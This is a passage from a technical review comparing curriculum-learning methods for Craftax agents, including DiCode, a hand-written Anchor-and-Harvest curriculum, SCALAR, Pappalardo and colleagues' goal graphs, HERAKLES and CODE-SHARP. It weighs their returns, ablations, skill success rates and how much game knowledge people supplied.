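DiCode with its largest model probably does even better than the hand-written curriculum. If the two studies are treated as one experiment, the six hand-written runs average 46.4 points, about 2.2 below DiCode (95% interval roughly 0.8 to 3.5). Compared with plain PPO agents from the same study, DiCode gained 7.0 points and the hand-written curriculum gained 4.8 and 4.2, or 60% to 70% as much. DiCode with the 80-billion-parameter model had no advantage over the hand-written curriculum.

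However, these results come from separate studies, which may have used different versions of Craftax. Zhu and colleagues found that two of their agents scored 0.23 to 0.29 points higher in a newer version, though a difference of that size wouldn't close a gap of two points. They also didn't check whether DiCode's published agents could choose from all 43 actions, as their own could. This matters because hiding actions that can't work at a given moment makes learning easier. Zhu and colleagues sensibly offer the comparison only as context.

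A rerun of DiCode comes closer to a direct test. A collaborator of Zhu and colleagues trained three DiCode agents with a 235-billion-parameter model and reportedly tested them on the same 1,024 worlds as the hand-written curriculum. Their returns were 46.74, 50.93 and 48.64, averaging 48.77, while the first hand-written group averaged 46.75 in the matching test. This 2.0-point gap is close to the one between the published figures. The three runs differ by as much as four points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +7, so they can't settle the matter alone. But the rerun makes it less likely that DiCode's published return was a fluke or that a difference in testing produced its lead.

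### What longer plain training achieves

The hand-written curriculum's return is almost the same as the 46.6 points (20.6% of the maximum) that Zhu and colleagues cite for plain PPO after four billion steps. That PPO agent comes from Gautier Hamon's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX* (2024) and uses a transformer with memory, the same type of network that DiCode and the hand-written curriculum train. Hamon reports that it beat the agents in the original Craftax tests, reached the sewers (one floor below the Mines), and earned several advanced achievements.

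The hand-written curriculum seems to improve return about as much as doubling the training does. This may slightly overstate its benefit, because Zhu and colleagues' plain PPO agents needed two billion steps to reach 41.9 points, while the Craftax maintainers list the same kind of agent at 41.4 after one billion. Part of the difference probably comes from the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes in each update. Zhu and colleagues lowered it gradually over the full two billion steps, so their agents were only halfway through that schedule at one billion. Better settings might also help agents with a curriculum, but the size of either curriculum's lead depends on how well the researchers tuned the plain agent.

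Computing time changes the comparison with DiCode. On the same type of graphics card, plain PPO took about 23 hours and a reduced version of the hand-written curriculum took about 28, so the rules added roughly a fifth. Mitsides and colleagues found that DiCode took more than three times as long as plain PPO. Zhu and colleagues make no claim about efficiency, because their main runs used different hardware. Still, an agent could train on the hand-written curriculum for far more steps in the time DiCode takes, and nobody has reported what return it would reach.

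### Which skills the agents learned

The two curricula differ more clearly in skills than in return. The table shows success rates in the original game, in percent.

| | Hand-written, first group | Hand-written, second group | DiCode, published | DiCode, rerun | Plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 31.0 | 30.3 | 47 | not reported | 8.0 |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 26.4 | 23.9 | 32 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
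| Defeat a gnome warrior | 20.3 | 8.8 | 14.7 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 13.8 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 0.0 |

The first hand-written group beat DiCode's published rates against both kinds of gnome, even though its agents entered the Mines less often. Once there, they killed a warrior about three times out of four. Alone, this would suggest that the rules teach fighting better than the language model does.

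The second group doesn't support that conclusion. Its three agents succeeded against warriors in 24.6%, 1.8% and 0% of episodes, an average of 8.8% with a standard deviation of 13.7. All six hand-written runs average 14.5% against warriors and 10.3% against archers, close to DiCode's published 14.7% and 11.2%. DiCode's rerun was just as uneven, with warrior rates of 0.1%, 36.8% and 26.8%. Under both curricula, some agents learn to fight in the Mines and others with identical settings don't.

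Timing may explain much of this. Zhu and colleagues recorded when the warrior rate first passed 1% in each run of the first hand-written group. It happened in sessions 105, 102 and 40 out of 151, and by the end all three agents were about equally good. An agent that hasn't learned to fight after two billion steps might therefore only need more training. With three runs in a group, the average depends heavily on how many agents happened to learn in time.

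The difference in iron armour is steadier. DiCode's agents made the armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 30% or 31% in the two groups with hand-written curricula. Each suit is worth three points, so the extra suits account for about half a point of DiCode's lead in return. The Mines and their creatures account for very little of the lead, so most of it must come from achievements outside the table.

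Iron also accounts for part of the hand-written curriculum's advantage over plain PPO. Its first group collected iron and made iron tools and armour more often, which contributed about 1.5 of the 4.8 points. Entering the Mines, killing the two kinds of gnome and eating bats added 2.2. None of the hand-written runs earned any of the nine very advanced achievements. The game has nine floors, and the hand-written rules, like DiCode, moved agents about one floor deeper.

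### What makes the hand-written curriculum work?

Zhu and colleagues tested two parts of their design by removing them. In one version, the difficulty of each task stayed at its starting value. In another, practice episodes no longer began with progress from earlier play, so the agent started on the surface without inherited equipment. A third version made both changes. The researchers also counted how many runs learned to cope in the Mines, which required minimum success rates for entering the Mines, killing each kind of gnome and eating a bat.

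| Version | Average return ± standard deviation | Worst and best run | Runs that learned the Mines skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curriculum, first group | 46.70 ± 0.57 | 46.05, 47.10 | 3 of 3 |
| Full curriculum, second group | 46.08 ± 1.23 | 45.33, 47.50 | 1 of 3 |
| Fixed difficulty | 46.10 ± 1.18 | 45.22, 47.45 | 3 of 3 |
| No inherited progress | 46.42 ± 1.55 | 44.73, 47.78 | 2 of 3 |
| Both changes | 45.14 ± 2.79 | 42.68, 48.17 | 1 of 3 |

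Neither change alone had a clear effect on average return. With both changes, the average was only 1.6 points below the first group's, well within the variation between runs, and one of those agents had the highest return in the table. This is surprising because the method is partly named after the harvest. Agents that never started practice with harvested progress entered the Mines slightly more often, in 30.8% of episodes.

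Zhu and colleagues point out that the worst run in each version got worse as they removed more, while the best run did not. They suggest that the two mechanisms may make learning more reliable. That would be useful, because the gap between a good and a bad run is larger than most of the gaps between methods here. But the second group weakens this idea. It used the full curriculum, yet its results varied slightly more than those of the version with fixed difficulty, and only one of its three agents learned the Mines skills.

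The cause of the four- or five-point gain over plain PPO is therefore unknown. Possible causes include the list of tasks, the rule for choosing among them, the 20-point bonus, the extra materials and ore in some tasks, and the share of practice in the original game. Zhu and colleagues didn't remove any of these, and they didn't train an agent on the same tasks in random order, which would show whether the scoring formula matters. Almost any reasonable mixture of these tasks might do as well.

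In DiCode's own tests, return fell to 42.8, close to plain PPO, when the language model could set goals but not change the worlds, so a goal and a bonus may not be enough. The hand-written version with both changes was similar to that test but still gave some help with materials, ore and lighting. Its three runs returned 48.2, 44.6 and 42.7, too wide a range to tell whether that help made a difference.

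### When correct prerequisites get in the way

A person writing a curriculum for Craftax would naturally teach the agent skills in the order the game requires. Before building their own curriculum, Zhu and colleagues tried this with DiCode, using a 14-billion-parameter language model to write the training worlds. They added a graph of the 67 achievements, with 94 links from prerequisites to the achievements that need them, and strict rules for using the graph.

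Under the first rule, the system could direct the language model towards an achievement only if the agent's success rate on every direct prerequisite had reached 30% at some point. Under the second, the system rejected any training world that started the agent with a prerequisite it hadn't mastered, or on a floor it couldn't yet reach reliably.

Together, the two rules kept the agent out of the part of the game it most needed to practise. In five early runs, the success rate for entering the Mines never got above 20%, so the 27 achievements behind that step, including those involving gnomes and bats, were unavailable as targets throughout training. The second rule prevented the language model from starting the agent in the Mines instead. In one run, none of the archive's 25 tasks about gnome warriors started on the floor where gnome warriors live.

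The graph was accurate for ordinary Craftax, where an agent must enter the Mines before it can kill a gnome. But a training world can start the agent next to a gnome, so the agent can practise the fight without entering the Mines first. Strict prerequisite rules removed this freedom, which is the main advantage of building training worlds.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the rules in three ways. One version dropped only the ban on starting on a deeper floor. A "repaired" graph made entering the dungeon, which agents do in most episodes, the prerequisite for warriors, archers and bats, and kept the other 91 links. A "shuffled" graph swapped the ends of links at random until 79 of the original 94 were gone, so most of its links had nothing to do with the game. The table also includes DiCode with the same small model and no prerequisite rules.

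| Version, with the 14-billion-parameter model | Average return | Gnome warrior success in each run, % |
|---|---|---|
| No prerequisite rules | 44.5 | 21.1, 11.5, 17.4 |
| Original graph, all rules | 44.6 | 6.7, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Original graph, no ban on deeper floors | 46.6 | 21.0, 16.7, 17.3 |
| Repaired graph, all rules | 46.5 | 16.1, 16.2, 27.4 |
| Shuffled graph, all rules | 47.0 | 16.0, 25.1, 24.4 |

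Zhu and colleagues counted the deep skills as recovered in all three runs with the repaired graph, all three with the shuffled graph, and none of the three with the original graph under the same floor rule. This count is partly circular because they took the minimum success rates from one of the original-graph runs, which could hardly exceed its own rates. The warrior rates don't have this problem, and they differ just as clearly between the versions.

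The shuffled graph probably helped because it placed fewer achievements behind one step that the agent rarely completed, not because a random graph contains better advice than a correct one. Records from the repaired-graph runs fit this explanation. The rule about starting states exempted any prerequisite that the agent had mastered, which meant a success rate of 70%. The agent reached that rate for entering the dungeon between sessions 16 and 27. Before then, it had practised in only nine worlds that the language model wrote about gnomes or bats. Afterwards it practised in about 700, and roughly half of them started in the Mines or deeper.

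Practicing what comes after the locked step may also have helped the agent with that step. None of the runs with the original graph reached the 30% mark for entering the Mines, but three of the six runs with an altered graph did, all late in training. An agent that can survive in the Mines has more to gain by going there, so fighting practice could plausibly make it enter more often.

These experiments have weaknesses. All three shuffled runs used the same shuffled graph, so they test only one random arrangement. The repaired version also changed some of the reference material in the language model's prompt. Zhu and colleagues chose the four deep skills after looking at the results, and they used one game and one small language model. Even so, three different ways of opening the Mines to practice all had the same effect, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

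The hand-written curriculum reflects this lesson. It still has firm rules for when a task becomes available, but they are much looser. The agent can practice one floor beyond the deepest floor it reaches in at least 1% of ordinary episodes. Most of the knowledge about prerequisites goes into the score, which makes a task more or less likely without forbidding it.

In the table, DiCode's small model scored between 46.5 and 47.0 points with the ban on deeper floors removed or with either altered graph. The hand-written curriculum scored 46.75 in the same test. A small language model working within human rules therefore did about as well as the rules alone, and came within two points of a model with more than 16 times as many parameters.

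### Learning the structure from expert play

People can also supply a curriculum's structure by demonstration, without writing down any prerequisites. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of successful play. Its method, HiSD, divides each recording into stretches, such as gathering wood or making a table, and treats stretches that look alike as the same skill. It then groups sequences of skills that recur across the recordings into larger units. On a task that required a stone pickaxe, its divisions overlapped with the correct ones by 66% on average, compared with 45% and 30% for two earlier methods that had more information. An agent that used the resulting hierarchy learned to make a wooden pickaxe within about 30,000 steps, while PPO with only the basic actions failed. These results can't be compared with those of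 DiCode or the hand-written curriculum, because Harvey and colleagues changed Craftax a great deal. Their agent sees the whole map, its actions have no random effects, and it has 16 actions instead of 43. The 500 recordings for each task came from a search program with hand-written knowledge of the game, and the agent learned its individual skills by imitating them. Making a wooden pickaxe is also a much easier test, since agents trained on the native reward do it in nearly every episode of the ordinary game.

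## What does a language model add when people fix the goals?

When a language model both invents an agent's goals and influences the order of practice, a good result doesn't show which it did well. Pappalardo and colleagues separated the two by writing 256 Craftax goals themselves and using a language model only to help choose which goal the agent should practise next.

The list is much more detailed than the game's 67 achievements. It has seven goals for wood, from one piece up to 64, and separate goals for seeing, approaching, damaging and defeating almost every creature. In each episode, the agent earns one point for meeting its assigned goal and nothing for anything else. Meeting the goal ends the episode.

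### Why recent progress is a poor guide

Pappalardo and colleagues worked out that a curriculum can simply follow learning progress, practising the goal on which the agent will improve most, if three conditions all hold: all goals matter equally, practising one goal has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how much the agent can learn later.

Craftax breaks the last two conditions all the time, because one network learns every goal and most goals depend on earlier ones. The full value of practising goal m is

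$$V(m) = w_m\Delta_m + \sum_{k\neq m} w_k\Delta_k + F(m)$$

Here w is a goal's importance, Δ is the expected change in its success rate from the next round of practice, and F is the improvement that later practice will bring as a result. Learning progress estimates only Δ, using past rounds.

The gap is widest when only one goal matters. Suppose that goal is placing a furnace, and the agent is getting better at making a wooden pickaxe. The furnace goal shows no progress because its success rate is still zero. The pickaxe goal has zero importance, so despite the agent's progress, the curriculum gives it no more priority than looking at cows.

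### Two graphs, built before training

Pappalardo and colleagues give the language model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a long description of the game's rules, the goals and how the agent learns. They use its answers to build two graphs (networks of links between goals) before training starts, and don't run the model again after that.

In the learning-connectivity graph, a link from one goal to another means that getting better at the first should improve the agent's performance on the second or make later practice on it more productive. The prompt states that wood collected in one episode is gone in the next, so only what the network has learned can carry over. The model makes five passes over all 65,280 ordered pairs of goals, with the lists in a different order each time. A link's strength is the share of those passes in which the model included it.

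The feasibility-evidence graph shows when a goal becomes worth trying. The language model either labels a goal as one a beginner can practise straight away or lists up to three other goals the agent should manage first. The agent's average success rate on those goals then measures how ready it is for the new one. This measure can distinguish between two goals the agent has never completed, which learning progress can't do.

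### Scoring practice for 64 pieces of wood

In simplified form, the main score for practising goal m is

$$\text{score}(m) = \sqrt{|LP_m|}\,\left(w_m + D_m\right)$$

LP is the recent learning progress and D is the goal's expected benefit to other goals. To calculate D, the curriculum finds the strongest route through the links from m to each other goal and adds up the results, weighted by importance. A direct link counts for 0.3 times its strength, and a route of two links counts for 0.09 times the product of their strengths. The curriculum ignores longer routes and links to goals the agent already meets at least 90% of the time. The full rule rescales w and D to keep them comparable in size.

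In a made-up example, the only goal that matters is having 64 pieces of wood. The model links having 32 pieces to that goal in all five passes, having 16 pieces in four, and seeing a cow in none.

| Goal | Recent progress | Square root | w + D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have 64 wood | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Have 32 wood | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| Have 16 wood | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| See a cow | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

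Without D, all four scores would be zero and the curriculum would choose goals at random. With D, the 16-piece goal gets 62% of the practice that this score controls, and the 32-piece goal gets 38%. Once the agent reliably collects 16 pieces, progress on that goal stops and practice moves to 32. When the agent first collects 64 pieces, progress on the target begins and practice moves there.

This score determines 80% of the choices. Another 10% go to goals with success rates of 5% or less, chosen according to readiness. For example, if the model named collecting 32 pieces as the only evidence of readiness to collect 64, an agent that collects 32 in 40% of episodes would have a readiness of 0.4 for the target of 64. The last 10% are random. In the single-goal experiments, the target also gets a small fixed share of practice.

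In the best run on this goal, the agent also practised the smaller amounts heavily while its success rate on 64 pieces was still zero, and then moved to the target.

### Results on single goals

Pappalardo and colleagues trained five agents per method on each of four targets, for about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | Learning progress with both graphs | Learning progress alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% |
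| Have 64 wood | 17% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% |
| Defeat a skeleton | 67% | similar |

On the skeleton, the graphs saved time. Agents that used them reached a 50% success rate sooner in all five pairs of runs.

The comparison could be unfair to learning progress, which can't favour any other goal when one target has all the importance. The researchers therefore also tried giving half the importance to the target and spreading the rest over the other 255 goals. Learning progress alone still never produced a furnace or 64 pieces of wood, and it did worse on the dungeon.

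The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. The five dungeon runs had a standard deviation of 27 points, so the 95% confidence interval for their 44% average is about 11% to 77%. The average also depends on the settings. It fell to 16% with direct links only and rose to 54% with routes of up to three links, both well above 2%.

The choice of goals also makes the method look better, because the averages leave out goals on which the graphs didn't help enough. Pappalardo and colleagues tried candidate goals with one run per method and kept those on which at least one method had some success at the end of the run. They dropped the goals of seeing an orc soldier and getting a stone sword, and they included the trial runs in the final results.

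Even 44% is low compared with agents trained on the native reward, which enter the dungeon in most episodes. That reward, set by the game's designers, is still the better curriculum for this goal.

Most of the benefit came from the learning-connectivity graph. Adding it to learning progress helped on all four targets, and no method without it had any success on wood or the furnace at the end of training. Also adding readiness led to earlier success on three targets but later success on the furnace.

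### Why scrambled links still helped

To test whether the links had to be correct, Pappalardo and colleagues randomly reassigned the goals to positions in the learning-connectivity graph. They kept the graph's shape, the strengths of its links and the readiness information. Some of the gains remained, which suggests that they did not depend entirely on the model's knowledge of Craftax.

In the successful runs, the scrambled graph happened to give a lot of credit for approaching the ladder down (in the dungeon runs) or getting a wooden pickaxe (in the furnace runs). These are real prerequisites, so the agent got useful guidance by luck.

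The scoring rule probably makes such luck more common. It multiplies the expected benefit by recent progress, so a false link from defeating a fire elemental wastes no practice while the agent can't get near one. False links waste practice only on goals where the agent is improving, and many of those are useful early in the game anyway. The shuffled prerequisite graph in Zhu and colleagues' experiments instead helped by removing a barrier that kept agents from practising in the Gnomish Mines.

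The scrambled graph is a weak baseline, though, and links written by a person would make a stronger one. Many of the useful links are obvious, such as the one from 32 pieces of wood to 64. Zhu and colleagues' hand-written curriculum already scores a task partly by the achievements that depend on it, which is much the same idea as D. The language model may therefore save labour more than it adds insight, since it judged 65,280 pairs of goals in 320 requests and few people would want to do that by hand.

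### Learning all 256 goals

When all 256 goals mattered equally, the graphs made much less difference. Agents using them learned slightly faster at first, but after about three billion steps their average success rate was about 13%, similar to that of agents using learning progress alone. About 94% of the goals that either method achieved were achieved by both. When goals are equally important, learning progress can favour any goal on which the agent is improving, so it no longer has the weakness it had with a single target.

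The graphs helped more when the agent could reuse what it had learned. Pappalardo and colleagues gave a second type of agent 256 extra actions, one for each goal. If the agent chooses "obtain a wood pickaxe" while trying to place a furnace, the same network acts for the next 32 steps as if the pickaxe were its goal, then goes back to trying to place the furnace. Each extra action becomes available once the agent's success rate on that goal reaches one third.

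| Agent that can call learned behaviours | With both graphs | Learning progress alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| Goals achieved at least once in testing | 41.3% | 31.6% |

The second row amounts to about 106 goals compared with 81. The advantage may be larger here because the agent can immediately use a newly learned goal to reach other goals, so the order in which it learns them matters more.

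The calls seem to have mattered more than the language model. They roughly doubled the average success rate, from about 13% to 25.5%, and the graphs added another 5.8 points. The two types of agent have slightly different networks, so this comparison is approximate.

### Planning backwards from one goal

In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a language model one goal, such as collecting a diamond, and have it work out the skills needed to reach it. People constrain these skills through the prompt, which lists the items and achievements a skill can refer to and the kinds of skill to include, such as gathering resources and making tools.

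The model, GPT-5, reads a tutorial for the game and describes each skill by what it requires, what it uses up and what it produces. A conventional planning program then works backwards from the goal to skills that have no requirements. The agent trains on these skills in order, using a separate part of its network for each. It moves on to the next skill when its success rate reaches 30%.

The descriptions are often wrong in detail. GPT-5's first description had the agent gather 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and three of iron before looking for a diamond, partly because an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron in Minecraft. The model later corrects each description using records of the agent's first ten successes at that skill. For the diamond, this lowered the requirements to nine pieces of wood, five of stone and one of iron.

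The records cover the whole attempt, not just its start and end. Suppose a tool needs three pieces of iron but the plan supplies only two. The agent will succeed only when it happens to find another piece on the way. The starting inventory alone would suggest that two pieces are enough, but the full record shows the agent picking up the third.

SCALAR also saves the game state when a new skill's requirements are first met, which Zabounidis and colleagues call the frontier. Nine out of ten practice episodes then restart from a saved frontier state, so the agent doesn't repeat the earlier skills. Without these restarts, agents spent almost none of their training on killing the eight orcs that guard the way to the Gnomish Mines, whereas with them over 60% of training went to the current skill. Restarting even more often, in almost every episode, was worse because the agent got used to particular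 saved maps and did 12 to 18 points worse on new ones.

### SCALAR's results

Zabounidis and colleagues trained five agents per method for a billion steps. The baselines include two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and PQN, with several types of network. The first two rows are from Craftax-Classic and the others from full Craftax.

| Success rate | SCALAR | SCALAR with a transformer | Best baseline |
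|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a diamond | 88.2% | 45.0% | 46.9% |
| Eat a home-grown plant | 91.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| Enter the dungeon | 58.4% | 85.2% | 96.5% |
| Open the ladder to the Mines | 35.0% | 34.1% | 1.9% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 9.1% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The baselines earned rewards for every achievement, while SCALAR trained only for its target. For example, its agents trained to collect diamonds almost never made a sword, but most baseline agents did. Some of SCALAR's lead therefore comes from its narrower goal.

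The dungeon result shows the drawback of that focus. An agent can reach the dungeon without fighting zombies or skeletons, so the plan leaves out those fights. Agents trained on every achievement did learn to fight, and Zabounidis and colleagues think this helped them survive.

Correcting the descriptions improved SCALAR's success rates. Without saved states, SCALAR still collected diamonds in 88.2% of episodes. Removing the corrections as well lowered that figure to 67.3% and reduced success with the plant from 90.7% to zero. In another test, the researchers changed the recipe for a crafting table from two pieces of wood to three. The old descriptions then led to a diamond in only 0.7% of episodes, and correcting them brought the rate back to 86.7%. The language model queries for all the reported experiments together cost $2.83.

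### Did earlier agents never reach the Mines?

Gautier Hamon's PPO agent got past the Gnomish Mines to the sewers in 2024, before Zabounidis and colleagues published SCALAR. They describe their result as the first reported success in reaching the Mines in full Craftax, but this is true only in comparison with the baselines they ran. One of those baselines, a transformer, is based on Hamon's code.

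After two billion steps, the baselines in Zhu and colleagues' tests entered the Mines in 5.4% of episodes, and those in Mitsides and colleagues' tests did so in up to 9%. These baselines also had no language model. Bornemann and colleagues trained agents on the native reward and then on a task set in the Mines. Those agents got there in 41.6% of episodes, though they couldn't die.

SCALAR's 9.1% is therefore about what plain PPO can reach with twice the training. Better evidence of progress is that SCALAR's agents opened the ladder in about a third of episodes, while no baseline with the same number of steps did so in more than 2%.

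### Comparing diamonds in SCALAR and CODE-SHARP

CODE-SHARP's agents reportedly collected a diamond in 63.2% of episodes after 300 million steps, compared with 45.0% for SCALAR after a billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a clear win for CODE-SHARP, which started without a goal.

The 45.0% comes from SCALAR's transformer version. That is the fairer match for CODE-SHARP's network, which is also a transformer, but it leaves out the 88.2% that SCALAR reached with a simpler network. Saved states don't explain that higher figure, because the simpler version did just as well without them. (An appendix to *SCALAR* describes the two versions as similar on diamonds, which contradicts its main results.)

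SCALAR trained only the skills needed to get a diamond, while CODE-SHARP had to discover a diamond skill and train one agent on its whole archive of skills. Bornemann and colleagues point out that CODE-SHARP also reconsiders which prerequisite to pursue at every step, whereas SCALAR follows a fixed order. For example, a SCALAR agent starts looking for the entrance to the Mines only after killing eight orcs, although it could do both at once.

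The agents' observations may also matter. Zabounidis and colleagues gave all their agents the relative positions of the nearest blocks and creatures of each type. Their plain PPO agent collected a diamond in 35.4% of episodes after a billion steps, compared with 14.9% for Naderi and colleagues' agent after the same amount of training. The extra information could explain much of that gap, which is larger than the difference between 63.2% and 45.0%.

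### Turning mastered goals into single skills

Pappalardo's work and SCALAR use the language model between or before training runs. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to choose skills while the agent plays Crafter. The model, Mistral 7B, reads a description of the scene and the current goal, then picks a skill such as collecting wood. A network of two million parameters carries out the skill in up to 128 game steps. Both the language model and the network learn by reinforcement learning.

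Suppose the goal is a wooden pickaxe. The language model might choose to collect wood, place a table, collect more wood and craft the tool. If that works, HERAKLES joins all the game actions into one recording and trains the small network on it, with the pickaxe as the goal. Carta and colleagues call this compiling the skill. With enough practice, the small network can make the pickaxe by itself, and the language model can then choose "make wood pickaxe" as a single step towards collecting stone.

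At first, the model can choose only basic actions. Another copy of Mistral learns to predict how likely the small network is to achieve each goal from the current situation, and more achievable goals appear more often among the choices. The model therefore has more options as the agent learns.

Carta and colleagues gave HERAKLES a fixed list of 11 goals and assumed that another system had already generated it, although they present HERAKLES as a system for open-ended agents. Five goals involve walking to something, and the rest are collecting wood, stone or coal, placing a table or a furnace, and making a wooden pickaxe. Carta and colleagues also removed enemies, hunger and thirst, and the list ends well before iron and diamonds, so HERAKLES faced a much easier game than SCALAR did.

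The comparison used two baselines, POAD and FuN. In POAD, the same language model chooses every basic action without help from a small network. FuN is an older two-level method whose subgoals are vectors of numbers instead of named skills. The table gives averages over four runs, each with 30,000 choices by the upper level.

| Success rate | HERAKLES | FuN | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 93% | 10% | 0% |
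| Collect four pieces of wood (not trained) | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Make a wooden sword (not trained) | 69% | 0% | 1% |

On the original goals, HERAKLES had a Crafter score of 49.4, compared with 27.3 for FuN and 3.3 for POAD. When the researchers replaced the verbs in the goals with synonyms, HERAKLES's score fell by 16%, less than either baseline's.

Counting choices instead of game steps favours HERAKLES. One choice can cover 128 steps of play in HERAKLES but only one in POAD, so HERAKLES agents could see far more of the game within the same number of choices. POAD's failure still shows that the language model wasn't enough by itself. POAD's model had the same general knowledge about tables and pickaxes, but without learned skills to choose from, it almost never made a pickaxe.

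## How much did people still supply?

Bornemann and colleagues say CODE-SHARP's agents are trained "fully autonomously". This is accurate while the system runs, because nobody picks a goal or approves a skill. But people designed the system and gave the language model a lot of information about the game.

The word is easiest to understand by comparison with earlier work in Minecraft. In Voyager, a 2023 system, a language model writes programs that call ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting. Bornemann and colleagues report that the code behind those commands is 13,000 lines long, and they cite another Minecraft agent that learned from 33 years of annotated human play. CODE-SHARP's agents had neither kind of help and learned every movement by trial and error. The same is true of the other systems below, so they differ in what else people provided.

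| System | Goals | Reward | Order of practice | Starting states | Knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Language model, using verbs people allowed | People's captions and similarity formula | No schedule; suggestions follow the current scene | The game's normal start | Model's memory, people's captions and examples |
| OMNI | People at first, later the language model in a format people designed | Success checks from whoever wrote the goals | People's learning-progress formula and the model's view of what is interesting | The game's normal start | Model's memory and people's examples, plus source code in the 2026 comparison |
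| CODE-SHARP | Language model, within people's categories | Model writes the success checks; people's formula sets the amounts | Model names prerequisites; people's rules pick targets | The game's normal start | Source code and the model's memory |
| DiCode | Language model, combining achievements from the designers' list | Native reward and people's bonus formula | Model designs each new world; people's rules pick parents and replays | Language model, through an interface people built | People's description of the game, the model's memory |
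| SCALAR | People pick the target; the model works out the steps | Language model | Planning program, using the model's prerequisites | The normal start, then saved states the agent has reached | People's tutorial and the model's memory, corrected from play |
| Anchor-and-Harvest | People, from the designers' list | Native reward and people's fixed bonus | People's rules | The agent's recorded progress, adjusted by people's rules | People |

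No row of the table has a language model that both invents the goals and chooses where practice starts. CODE-SHARP's model could invent the goal of placing a torch at the edge of the light in the Gnomish Mines, but the agent had to travel there from the surface. DiCode's model could start the agent in the Mines, but it could set as goals only achievements that the designers had listed. These experiments therefore don't show how well the two abilities would work together.

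DiCode and Anchor-and-Harvest use the same goals and nearly the same reward, so the two-point gap between their returns reflects who designs and orders the practice. It doesn't show whether a language model can judge what is worth learning, because the game's designers had already decided that for both systems. CODE-SHARP is much better evidence on that question.

People also controlled how much practice each task gets. In every system except ELLM, people wrote the rules that determine what comes next based on the agent's success rates. In SCALAR, for example, a planning program sets the sequence, but people chose the 30% success rate at which the agent moves on.

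### Advice inside the prompts and examples

Some of the human contribution is easy to miss because it sits in worked examples and instructions. DiCode's four starting worlds are a good case:

- In the first, the agent has to collect coal. It already has a wooden pickaxe and sword, and five blocks of coal lie four to eight tiles away.
- Another asks it to kill a zombie. It has a wooden sword, a zombie is nearby, and it recovers health five times as fast as normal.
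- The crafting world asks for a wooden pickaxe and gives the agent a sword for safety, with very few enemies.
- The survival world asks it to eat, drink and sleep, again with very few enemies.

All four examples put three cows within easy reach. Together they show most of the techniques the language model uses in its later worlds, such as providing equipment, placing materials nearby and reducing the number of enemies. The model's first worlds build directly on these examples.

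DiCode's starting worlds include examples of how to help an agent, and its prompt includes suggestions to add a requirement and skip steps the agent has mastered. Mitsides and colleagues therefore give the model too much credit when they write that it "spontaneously develops" the strategies of a teacher, such as withdrawing resources as the agent improves. The model itself decided which help to withdraw, and when, based on the agent's success rates. This is still valuable, since the version of DiCode without those rates or a parent world did no better than plain PPO.

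CODE-SHARP's program template gives a bigger hint, because it already lays out the separate branches that let a single SHARP handle XLand-MiniGrid's changing recipes. People worked out that solution, and the language model filled in the recipes. The prompt also refers to features of XLand-MiniGrid when it warns against skills that accept "any colour" or "any door state". Someone moving CODE-SHARP to a very different game might have to rewrite such passages, and the experiments don't measure how much work that would take.

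SCALAR's prompts also include lessons from play. The prompt for correcting a skill states that tools don't wear out and instructs the model to keep a tool in the requirements unless the record proves it unnecessary. If a skill keeps failing because the agent starves, the prompt instructs the model to add a prerequisite that is useful for survival, such as a sword, rather than "eat a cow", which the agent would do once and then go hungry again.

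One of these instructions, in SCALAR's prompt, asks for estimates that lean "slightly higher for a safe margin". Zabounidis and colleagues attribute GPT-5's inflated estimates, such as 19 pieces of wood for a diamond, to its knowledge of Minecraft, but the instruction may explain part of the excess.

Anchor-and-Harvest uses no prompts, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their program relies on knowledge of recipes, floors and dependencies in place of what a language model would supply. Both approaches need somebody who understands the game. With a language model, that person can describe the game in words or hand over its code, but still has to build an interface or template. Mitsides and colleagues say DiCode's interface has to be built only once for each new domain. Without a language model, the person also has to turn their knowledge of the game into tasks and rules.

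### Taking away the source code

The source code is the most informative of these inputs because it contains every recipe. Bornemann and colleagues tested how much CODE-SHARP depends on it by running the system on Craftax-Classic with and without the code. Both versions used Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and much smaller model than the one in their main experiment. Without the code, the model was told only what information the game's state contains and which kinds of object and creature exist.

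| Success on the 22 achievements | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| With source code | 73.3% | 96.3% |
| Without source code | 62.3% | 96.8% |

The median hardly moved because it doesn't depend on how badly the agents do on their worst achievements, and half of the 22 still had success rates of 96.8% or more. The mean fell by 11 points because the agents no longer reached some achievements at all. Without the code, CODE-SHARP never produced working skills for making iron tools or mining diamonds. In the main experiment, the iron pickaxe, iron sword and diamond together contributed 9.3 points to the mean, so losing them could explain most of the drop.

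The language model was given no recipes, so it used Minecraft's, which are wrong for Craftax. An iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron and two sticks in Minecraft, but one piece each of wood, coal and iron in Craftax-Classic.

If a program for that recipe requires three pieces of iron, the agent wastes time collecting two it doesn't need, but it can still make the pickaxe. If the program leaves out coal, the agent can't make the pickaxe at the table and furnace unless it happens to be carrying some. Bornemann and colleagues make the same distinction more generally: an agent can still learn when an assumption is imprecise, but not when it is wrong in kind.

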